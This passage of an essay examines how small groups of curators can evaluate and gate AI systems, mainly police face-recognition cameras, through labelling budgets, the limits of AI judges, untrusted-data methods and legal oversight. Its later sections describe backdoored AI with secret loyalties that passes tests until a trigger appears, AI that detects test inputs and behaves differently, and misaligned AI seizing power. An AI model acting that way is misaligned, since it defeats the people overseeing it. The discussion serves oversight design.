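The real need may be smaller, because the formula guards against the worst possible builder. The study of Kaggle competitions suggested a minimum of 10,000 cases, which three labellers could finish in about 500 hours. But the table leaves out labelling 200 fresh pairs a month, which adds 120 hours a year, and certifying that wrongful actions are rarer than one in 100,000, which takes 300,000 clean cases, or 15,000 hours.

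Curators who film volunteers under their real names hardly need labellers, but they need many volunteers. If half of the 6,279 pairs in a five-point set show two different people and nobody appears in more than one pair, the force must recruit about 9,400 people for each set.

A group small enough to share an office could therefore protect one narrow system against large declines, but not also watch for a one-point loss at night in a single district. A government with fifty different automated systems would need about fifty such groups, unless software can do most of the labelling.

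### How much work an AI judge can save

*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) calculates how much human labelling an AI judge can replace. The judge marks each output of another model as right or wrong. People mark a small random sample of the same outputs, and engineers use those marks to correct the judge's errors.

Without this correction, a judge can rank models backwards. Suppose a judge gets 84 percent of face pairs right. Network A gets those pairs and another 6 percent right, for a true score of 90. Network B gets those pairs and another 10 percent right, for a true score of 94. Each pair has only two possible answers, so when a network and the judge are both wrong about a pair, they agree. Network A therefore agrees with the judge on 94 percent of pairs and network B on only 90, so the judge gives the better network the lower score.

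Engineers correct the judge by subtracting its average error on the outputs that people have checked. If it approves 93 percent of 100,000 outputs, but approves 92 percent of a checked sample where people approve 89, the corrected score is 93 − 3 = 90 percent. The benefit depends on ρ, the correlation between the judge's marks and the true ones. However many outputs the judge marks, it can do no more than multiply the effective number of human labels by

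1 / (1 − ρ²).

Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² can't exceed one half when the judge's marks are right no more often than the tested model's answers. Such a judge can therefore cut the number of human labels needed by half at most. For the one-point gate, halving the labels would reduce the seven full-time labellers to three or four.

The experiments used general-knowledge questions and comparisons of chatbots' answers. Using a model as the judge reduced the number of human labels needed by less than half, and often by much less, except when leading models judged a far weaker one. A judge can agree with people most of the time and still save no labels. For example, a judge that approves everything agrees with people about most of an accurate model's outputs.

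A judge that makes only a fraction ε of the tested model's mistakes raises the limit from 2 to 2/ε. For example, a large network that is too slow for street cameras might make a tenth as many errors as the one in service. Using it as the judge could then reduce the human labels needed to a twentieth at best. The limit doesn't apply where checking an answer is much easier than producing it, as when a program confirms that a booking has reached the database.

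The same limit applies to people who give quick opinions. In the study described earlier, passport officers accepted 14 percent of the wrong photographs, so they would be a weak check on a network that accepts only 3 percent. But fingerprints and named volunteers remain useful no matter how good the network becomes.

A release gate also has to compare two versions, which is harder than scoring one. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) explains that a correction that suits one model may not suit another, so curators may need human labels for both. They also have to adjust the pass mark, which *Noisy but Valid* (2026) does by measuring the judge's error rates on a small human-labelled set. If a judge flags 90 percent of real failures and 5 percent of good outputs, it will flag 6.7 percent of the outputs of a network that fails 2 percent of the time. A gate that tolerates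 a 2 percent failure rate should therefore compare the share of outputs the judge flags with 6.7 percent.

Curators who are short of time may let the LLM judge write the reference answers too. In the reference set used by *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), human experts scored 15 of the 54 code directories, and a model calibrated against their scores labelled the other 39. The paper calls this a real weakness, because its agreement figures mostly compare one model's judgement with another's.

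### Using a little trusted data to sort a lot

Curators' labels can also help engineers decide which parts of a large, unreliable training log to believe. Charikar, Steinhardt and Valiant call this semi-verified learning in *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016). A program receives n data points, of which an unknown share α are real, meaning drawn independently from the distribution the program is supposed to learn about. The rest may be biased or chosen by an adversary. The program also receives a few points that people have verified as real.

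If half the data are fake, the fake half may look exactly like the real half with a different average, and no program could tell from the data alone which half is real. A program can still produce a short list of possible answers, at least one of which is close to the truth, because fake points that resemble the real ones can move the answer only slightly, and those that differ greatly form a separate cluster. The verified points then show which answer on the list is close to the truth. Choosing among m answers takes a number of verified points roughly proportional to log m, so a list of 1,000 needs only about three times as many as a list of ten.

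Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, applied a similar idea to crowdsourced ratings. A manager wants to find the best items, but only a share α of the raters are reliable, and the others may lie and work together. The reliable raters roughly agree, so they form one large group with similar ratings. At most 1/α separate groups can be that large. The manager rates a few items personally and picks the group that agrees best with those ratings.

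Let β be the share of items that the manager wants to keep, and ε the acceptable loss of average quality on a scale from 0 to 1. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the manager has to rate about 1/(βε²) items, and each rater about

1 / (βα³ε⁴).

Neither number grows with the size of the collection. If the manager wants the better half of the items, accepts a loss of 0.1 and can rely on half the raters, the formulas give 200 ratings for the manager and 160,000 for each rater. Steinhardt and colleagues think that the raters' number could probably be smaller and that the manager's is close to the minimum. The manager has to rate some items because a dishonest majority can copy the honest raters' pattern of scores and attach it to different items.

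In some conditions, the reliable group can be tiny. Meister and Valiant (2017), in *A Data Prism*, consider evaluators who each answer yes or no about r randomly chosen items. The good evaluators are wrong with probability p, and the others can answer however they like. With a fixed number of verified answers, a program can recover nearly all the true ones if the share of good evaluators is greater than

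1 / (2 − 2p)^r.

If each evaluator judges ten items and the good evaluators never make mistakes, it is enough for slightly more than one evaluator in 1,024 to be good. If the good ones are wrong 10 percent of the time, the share must be above about one in 357. When the share is exactly at the limit, the bad evaluators can choose answers that leave no information in the dataset. The method also needs more than n^r evaluators, where n is the number of items and r is the number each evaluator judges. For 1,000 items, that is more than 10³⁰ people if each judges ten items. If each judges two, it is more than a million people, and more than a quarter of them must be good.

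A police force could treat its own officers as the crowd. Each officer records whether an alert was right, and the curators check a few hundred of those alerts against fingerprints to learn whose records to trust. This could work even if most officers were careless, as long as the reliable ones made independent mistakes and broadly agreed with the curators about what counts as a correct alert. Their mistakes would not be independent if the officers shared a background and therefore confused the same faces.

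The network's own log is a worse source because the network chose everything in it, and no method can recover the wanted people it never matched. Charikar and colleagues note that, in general, untrusted data can't reduce the need for trusted data unless something is known about the untrusted data. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (2025) also explains that earlier methods produced only rough lists of answers, so the answer chosen using the verified points could be far from the truth.

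### Keeping an AI system as the reference

A frozen set of photographs can test only what its curators thought to include. For more flexibility, *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, Forethought, 2023) proposes that an institution could store a whole AI system that understands the institution's aims and ask it for a judgement whenever something new comes up. With error-correcting codes and copies in many places, the stored system could remain unchanged for millions of years.

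The systems that do the daily work have to learn about the world, and learning might change their aims. Forethought therefore suggests often resetting them to a state the institution has thoroughly tested. If a job needs a long memory, less experienced copies can supervise and repeatedly test the system doing it. For an important decision, the institution starts several unaltered copies of the original system and gives each a different summary of the evidence, with the arguments in a different order. If the order changes their answers, those answers depend on something other than the merits of the case. The institution can then choose a safe option and keep its systems away from that question.

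A majority vote among copies of a system protects against occasional random changes. If each of nine copies has an independent 10 percent chance of having drifted, the chance that a majority have drifted is about 0.09 percent. If an institution could protect itself from drift this way, it would hardly need human curators after the start. A few people could specify its aims once and leave the copies to apply them.

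The argument assumes that AI can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, and that people have solved alignment, the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims they intend. Forethought argues that an easier version of alignment would be enough, since a dominant institution could use slow, expensive methods and would not need AI more intelligent than people. If nobody solves alignment, Forethought expects misaligned AI to end up in control. The argument therefore gives a police force little reason to leave today's software unattended.

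The paper describes the case for preserving information as solid, but the case that AI systems would keep their aims as less certain, because it has no argument that rules out every source of drift. Voting removes only random changes. A misleading report that would persuade the original system will probably persuade all nine copies, so the vote will be unanimous.

Some inputs are also impossible to test. A system could behave well until it saw the factors of a number too large for its testers to factor, which would show that it was not being tested. Forethought suggests supervising a system whenever it receives such an input, and inspecting its internal computations for signs of bad intentions. Forethought thinks it more likely than not that an institution willing to pay for this could develop AI transparent enough to inspect.

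Testing is easiest when the testers are at least as capable as the system they test. A dominant institution could ensure this by never improving its AI, but an army with rivals has to keep upgrading or the enemy's systems will overtake its own, so it has to use older systems to judge more capable ones. Forethought suggests that several older systems could together check one that is only slightly better, but the army would have to get this right at every upgrade.

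### What a small group overlooks

The curators' main difficulty is that they can't label a case none of them has thought of. Suppose each curator has a 10 percent chance of thinking of a particular danger, such as false matches between two masked faces. If they think independently, five curators will all miss it 59 percent of the time, and fifty about 0.5 percent of the time. Ten people from the same police academy may do little better than one, because they have seen the same kinds of cases. The group can widen its range by asking outsiders to suggest cases without showing them the sealed set.

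A large workforce also notices faults by accident. When thousands of officers check identities themselves, they notice alerts that make no sense. If machines take over those checks, the curators see only the cases they sample, and a fault that affects one neighbourhood may never appear among 200 fresh pairs a month.

Other outputs are hard to judge even when the curators can see them. A curator can compare a face with a fingerprint record, but may have no way to tell whether a plan for moving 200 patrol drones is better than last month's. An AI judge might help if finding flaws in a plan is easier than making a good one. If judging a plan is as hard as writing one, the limit Dorner and colleagues found applies again.

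Evaluation by experts depends on the particular people involved. *EuroExec* (2026), a test of language models on business decisions, found human evaluation the best way to assess such open-ended work. It also warns that another batch of evaluators would give different numbers. Once the original experts become unavailable, adding newer models would mean repeating the whole study. A small group of curators has the same weakness. If two of its five members retire, a change in the next year's scores may come from their replacements rather than the system. New members can guard against this by relabelling old cases before they see the earlier answers.

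### Why rulers may choose worse curators

So far we have assumed that the curators are competent and want the system to work. A ruler, however, may prefer loyalty to competence. *Dictators and their Viziers* (Egorov and Sonin, 2011) models a dictator who must choose a deputy while others plot to take power. A more competent deputy is better at telling which plotters are likely to succeed, and so is more dangerous to the dictator. Weak and vulnerable rulers therefore hire mediocre but loyal people.

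Betrayal is more attractive to a deputy who can judge which plots will succeed. Suppose half of all plots would succeed, and a deputy gains 3 by joining a successful plot and loses 5 by joining a failed one. A deputy who can't tell them apart loses 1 on average by joining, and so stays loyal. One who can tell them apart joins only the plots that will succeed, and gains 3 each time. Threats can't fully solve the dictator's problem, because a dictator who has lost power can no longer punish anyone.

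*The Loyalty-Competence Trade-Off in Dictatorships and Outside Options for Subordinates* (Zakharov, 2016) focuses on subordinates' prospects elsewhere. Capable officials can expect good positions under someone else, so they have less reason to keep the present dictator in power. Gehlbach credits Egorov and Sonin with the first model of the trade-off between loyalty and competence in autocracies, and is working with colleagues on a theory in which a dictator's right-hand man can try to replace the dictator.

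Curators of a police or military system have knowledge that plotters would want. A good curator of a camera network, for example, knows which disguises it can't recognise and which streets it covers badly. A cautious ruler might therefore appoint people who won't look for such faults or won't report them.

Relying on a small trusted group would lower the quality of the set. If loyal but careless labellers are wrong on 10 percent of pairs instead of 5, and their errors are independent, the majority of three is wrong on 2.8 percent of pairs instead of 0.7. That is too many wrong labels for a gate that is supposed to measure accuracy to within one point. Recruiting all the labellers from one family or region would make the labels even worse, because they would share blind spots.

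The theory doesn't predict how bad a given ruler's curators will be. *Why Yes Men Are So Incompetent* (The Moscow Times, 2013), by someone who helped develop the 2011 model, calls it a "toy model" that is often impractical for precise forecasts. Comparing photographs also takes less political judgement than advising a dictator. A ruler could divide the work so that no labeller knows the network's weaknesses, and could check a sample of labels against fingerprints. But someone would still have to combine the results, and would then know what the network misses.

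### What curators can refuse

Curators can refuse to approve a version, delay a new reference set, or label cases against their employer's wishes. These powers are weaker than soldiers' power to prevent a shooting by refusing to fire on a crowd, because the cameras keep running last week's network when curators refuse to approve an update. Their refusal hurts the ruler only as that network goes out of date, which might take a few weeks in a year like 2020 and much longer in a year when little changes.

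Labelling gives the curators little control over how the ruler uses the cameras. A curator who objects to the pursuit of protesters can't express that objection by honestly labelling who is in each image. False labels would favour networks that misidentify people, and innocent passers-by might suffer most. Curators have more influence over a set that marks crowds as threatening or harmless, where two of three labellers could work together to decide any case by majority vote. But a release gate can only accept or reject the versions that the builders offer, so even with these labels the curators can't force the builders to produce a gentler version.

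The people in command can also bypass the curators, much as Microsoft's engineers bypassed their own protection system and British police leaders reversed the stricter match threshold. To make a refusal binding, engineers could program the cameras to accept only software signed with the secret keys of at least three of the five curators. Any three curators could then block an update by refusing to sign. But if the other two were willing to sign, the ruler would need to replace only one of the three, and an engineer with full control of the cameras could remove the check.

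*AI-enabled coups*, by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), explains why the number of people matters. Someone who wanted to seize power has usually needed many soldiers and officials to cooperate, and any of them could refuse. If AI systems that obey one leader do the work of these people, the leader no longer needs their support. A ruler who needs 5,000 officers to break up a protest is in trouble if a thousand stay at home, but could easily replace seven labellers who refused to cooperate.

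The paper also warns that a developer could build military robots with secret loyalties, which would pass every security test but later help the developer take power. A reference set gives little protection against this. If the robots wait for a particular signal, they will behave correctly in every test that doesn't contain it, and curators who don't know the signal can't include it. Larger sets of ordinary cases would not help, so testers would have to inspect the software and how it was trained.

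The ruler is exposed to the same danger. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* argues that people who use AI to seize power have to trust it, because they can't easily use humans to control it. They may therefore make it easy for misaligned AI to take power for itself. If a ruler has replaced the army with machines and chosen the curators for loyalty, few people remain who could detect a change in the machines' behaviour, and even fewer could stop the machines.

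### Giving the set to courts and legislatures

The arrangement works the same way no matter who employs the curators. A legislature could decide what the cameras may be used for and how much accuracy a new version may lose. A separate public body could hold the sealed set and the signing keys, and a court could settle disputes about labels. The police would run the cameras but could not install a version the public body rejected.

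Such a body could test for legality as well as accuracy. Its curators could put volunteers on a dummy list, withdraw some of their warrants, and send them past the cameras to check that those whose warrants were withdrawn trigger no alerts. The court's records show which warrants are still valid, so the correct result is as easy to verify as a person's identity.

They would also need to inspect the real list, since tests with a dummy list can't show who is on the real one. If 20 of 10,000 entries have no warrant, a random check of 200 has only about a one-in-three chance of finding any of them, so a small sample is not enough. Software could instead compare every entry with the court's register each night and report any differences to a judge.

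The body also has to check that the cameras run the version it tested. It can compare a hash of the approved network's files with hashes of the files on cameras that its inspectors choose at random. These checks need little labour, but labelling takes the same time whether it is done for a court or a dictator. A public body that wanted one-point accuracy for 12 separate scores would still need about 92 labellers, and a legislature would have to pay for them every year.

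A public reference set should be harder to corrupt than a ruler's, but easier to change lawfully. Forethought suggests it could be good for an institution to resist all change except through a few processes that people endorse, such as democratic voting or moral reflection. For the cameras, this means the police can't alter the set on their own, but a new law can narrow the permitted uses or switch the system off. The curators then issue a new version of the set, with a record of which law required it.

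Public curators can also give in to pressure, so the legislature would have to protect them. It could let several parties nominate them for fixed terms and require them to publish the number of versions they reject. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, which would limit the damage if one developer built a secret loyalty into its AI. Courts could refuse to admit evidence from any version without the curators' signatures. That would give police a reason to wait for approval when they want convictions, but not when they only want to frighten protesters.
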